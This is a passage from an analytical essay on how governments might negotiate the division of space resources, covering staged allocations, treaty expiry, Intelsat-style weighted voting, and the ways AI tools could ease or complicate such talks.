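Governments can also allocate some resources now and the rest later. The Plan A supplement considers allocating 10% of the resources beyond the Solar System at first, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. One of its critics would divide space into shells 1,000 light-years thick and allocate each shell separately. Within the Solar System, governments could begin with the lunar poles and leave asteroids and sunlight for later.

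Small tranches limit the damage from a bad decision and leave something for claimants that don't exist yet, but they provide less of the insurance that makes an early deal valuable. Suppose two powers would split 100 points equally today, but expect that one of them, equally likely to be either, will soon be strong enough to insist on 90% of whatever remains. Dividing everything now gives each power 50 points, while dividing only a tenth now leaves one with 86 and the other with 14. A power that valued resources logarithmically, as in Forethought's example, would consider that gamble only as good as about 35 guaranteed points.

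Later rounds need rules against manipulation too. If each person received an equal share in every round, a group could increase its total by creating many digital copies of its members. Basing shares on existing industry would instead give the winners of the first round an advantage in the second.

A treaty with a fixed expiry date has a similar weakness. Forethought discusses a deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commits the parties to negotiate again near the end. Governments might sign it more readily because it would not bind their successors forever. But if both powers expect their relative strength to decide the new terms, each has a reason to increase its strength before the talks.

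Treaty expiry dates are much safer when progress is slow. Suppose two claimants have equal industry, and one starts a build-up a year before the other. If industry doubles every year, the early starter will have two-thirds of their combined capacity when the treaty expires. Its rival foresees this and plans to start earlier still, so the race can move earlier until it takes up the treaty's whole term and wrecks it. If industry doubles every four years, a year's head start gives the early starter only 54% of the combined capacity.

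Intelsat avoided this problem because its interim agreement set a deadline for talks but no date on which the rules would lapse. The interim agreement stayed in force for eight and a half years, until the permanent one replaced it. This arrangement protects existing members from suddenly having no rules, but it also lets anyone who likes the interim terms delay their replacement. If voting shares moved closer to equality with each year of delay, the largest member would have a reason to finish the talks.

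Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests "if-then" commitments, which take effect only once a specified condition is met. For example, limits on the use of space resources could begin once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments would give up nothing until then, and few can be sure today whom the limits would restrain.

The time the trigger leaves depends on how fast the space economy grows. Starting at 1% of the size of Earth's economy, it needs between six and seven doublings to match it, assuming Earth's economy doesn't grow. That takes nearly seven years with annual doublings and about 27 with four-year doublings, but little more than a year if industry doubles every ten weeks. The measure also has to be hard to cheat. Asteroid factories that only build more factories would sell nothing, so a trigger based on sales could miss the most important growth.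 Measuring energy use or the mass of machinery would work better.

### Fewer seats at the table

Intelsat's interim agreement limited the size of its governing committee by giving seats only to members with at least 1.5% of the investment. Smaller members could pool their shares to reach 1.5% and send one representative. Votes were proportional to investment, but important decisions needed a total vote at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's share. The United States had the largest share, so it could block anything but needed allies to pass anything important.

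Weighted votes stop small claimants from holding up the large ones, but the parties must first agree on the weights. Fixed weights become outdated as newcomers grow, and a strong newcomer with few votes may prefer to leave. Weights that follow current strength make claimants compete for position again. Intelsat's permanent agreement tied investment to each member's use of the satellites, so heavy users paid more. A similar rule for lunar mining could backfire, because states might extract ice just to gain votes, much as Texas oil companies drilled unnecessary wells to gain quotas.

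Negotiating in blocs reduces the number of seats at the table without needing a formula. The signatories of the Artemis Accords and the partners in the Chinese-Russian lunar station could in theory negotiate through the United States and China. But the two camps would be hard to match. Ari observes that after the UN route failed, the United States turned to agreements on norms, while China turned to joint projects such as the lunar station. Neither camp has authorised its leader to bargain for all its members, and a few countries belong to both.

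Companies are the easiest claimants to combine, because the Outer Space Treaty already makes each government responsible for its own companies. Intelsat, for example, used two agreements. Governments signed the first, and a telecommunications body chosen by each government could sign the second, which covered operations. The United States chose Comsat, a private company. This gave Comsat a role in Intelsat without letting it make its own demands as an extra claimant.

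This works only if governments supervise companies to a similar standard. Otherwise a mining company can register wherever the rules are weakest. Sandler's conference could help by defining the "authorization and continuing supervision" that the treaty requires. But a shared definition would not stop a powerful company from shaping its government's position, and a government with one dominant launch company may bargain mostly for that company.

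### Cheaper talks and better information

AI could reduce the time and effort that negotiating takes. It can translate drafts, compare hundreds of proposed changes and look for trades that human delegates have missed. Software could explore a bargain between every pair of parties at once, even in a large group.

In the earlier contest for a prize of 100 points, each party spent 5 points on negotiating, so an agreement was worthwhile only with 18 parties or fewer. If AI cut that to half a point, the limit would rise to 198, roughly the number of states in the world. This is the best argument that AI could help more claimants reach agreement. It applies mainly to modest prizes, because a large enough prize justifies the expense of human diplomats anyway.

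Skilled negotiators do not always reach agreement. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy, ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game in an online league. Diplomacy's seven players negotiate in private messages, so Cicero could handle several parties at once. But the game rewards players for beating the others. AI negotiators working for different governments might likewise use their skill to hold out for better terms.

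Speeding up talks also does not make delegates disclose private information, since an AI delegate has the same reason as a human one to understate how much its state would gain.

Even imprecise verification could change this. The satellite network described earlier costs $10 million per state and brings each state a benefit of $5 million to $25 million. Suppose inspectors could place each state's benefit within a band $5 million wide, and each state were charged the bottom of its band. The charges would be $5 million, $10 million, $15 million or $20 million, an average of $12.5 million. No state would pay more than the network was worth to it, and the charges from a hundred states would almost certainly cover the cost. With bands twice as wide, the charges would average only $10 million and would fall short about half the time.

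Inspectors can measure the ice in a crater, the output of a factory or the number of launches, but they can't easily determine how much a government values prestige or what it plans to do with a secret weapon. Forethought suggests that AI could check compliance without revealing compromising information, for example by reporting only whether a site meets the rules. Each government would still need to know that the inspecting system does what its builders promise.

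AI could also decide disputes. Forethought proposes that the parties choose a model from a developer they all roughly trust, fix the wording of the question in advance and test the model for fairness. It notes that the parties would have to negotiate over which model to use, and this gets harder as their number grows.

### When AI makes agreement harder

Forethought also discusses how a state could install AI systems that would punish it for breaking a deal, or how two powers could jointly build an impartial force to protect the terms. These arrangements address the fear that a stronger side will break its promise later, which easier negotiation and better information cannot remove.

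The same technology could make governments more stubborn by stopping them from backing down after they vow to reject any offer below a certain share. In the earlier example based on Miettinen and Vanberg's model, the chance that four such vows all hold would rise from about 6% to 66% if AI made each one 90% reliable. Negotiators would need to allow AI commitments that enforce a signed agreement but forbid those that lock in a demand beforehand, and a government could easily pass off the second kind as the first.

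AI will also make claims easier to file. Filing can already take little effort. In 2021, Rwanda filed plans with the International Telecommunication Union for more than 300,000 satellites, far more than anyone had ever launched. With AI, a small company could survey thousands of asteroids from public telescope data, write a mining plan for each and answer every legal objection. If a treaty gave priority to whoever filed first, filings could arrive faster than officials could read them.

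Officials would have their own AI to sort the claims, but faster sorting doesn't reduce the incentive to file. Requiring a deposit would reduce it, if claimants lost the deposit when they failed to start work within a few years. Deposits favour rich claimants, so the rules might charge less for a first site and more for each additional one. Companies could then split themselves into many small firms to pay the lower rate, unless governments had to vouch for who owned each firm.

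### Whether the tools would arrive in time

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for deal-making early, so that they are in wide use before progress becomes very fast. Slow progress in the physical economy makes this easier, because software can improve drafting and analysis long before robots can build mines. Governments would have years to see where the tools fail.

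Checking compliance also requires hardware. Astral Codex Ten reports that the devices for monitoring data centres under Plan A would take one or two years to develop, which is at least half of a two-year window but at most a fifth of a ten-year one. Inspecting machinery on asteroids would take longer because inspectors would have to travel there. Building trust may take the longest, as Forethought warns that the most promising enforcement methods might seem too strange or untested to the people who would have to rely on them.

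A deal can also lose value while the parties wait for better tools, because they learn who is likely to win. Suppose the two evenly matched powers in Forethought's example have a 40% chance of agreeing today, and AI would raise that chance to 70%. Trying for a deal today is then worth about 3,900 units on average. Trying later is worth about 4,200 if one power's chance of winning has reached 90% by then, but only about 2,600 if it has reached 95%.

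Governments can avoid some of this problem by settling the shares early and leaving the methods of inspection for later. Such an agreement would need a rule for what happens if no method proves good enough. The simplest rule is to ban large-scale extraction until one does, which gives the states that most want to mine a reason to develop a good method. But states that fear being left behind would have a reason to keep finding fault with every method proposed.
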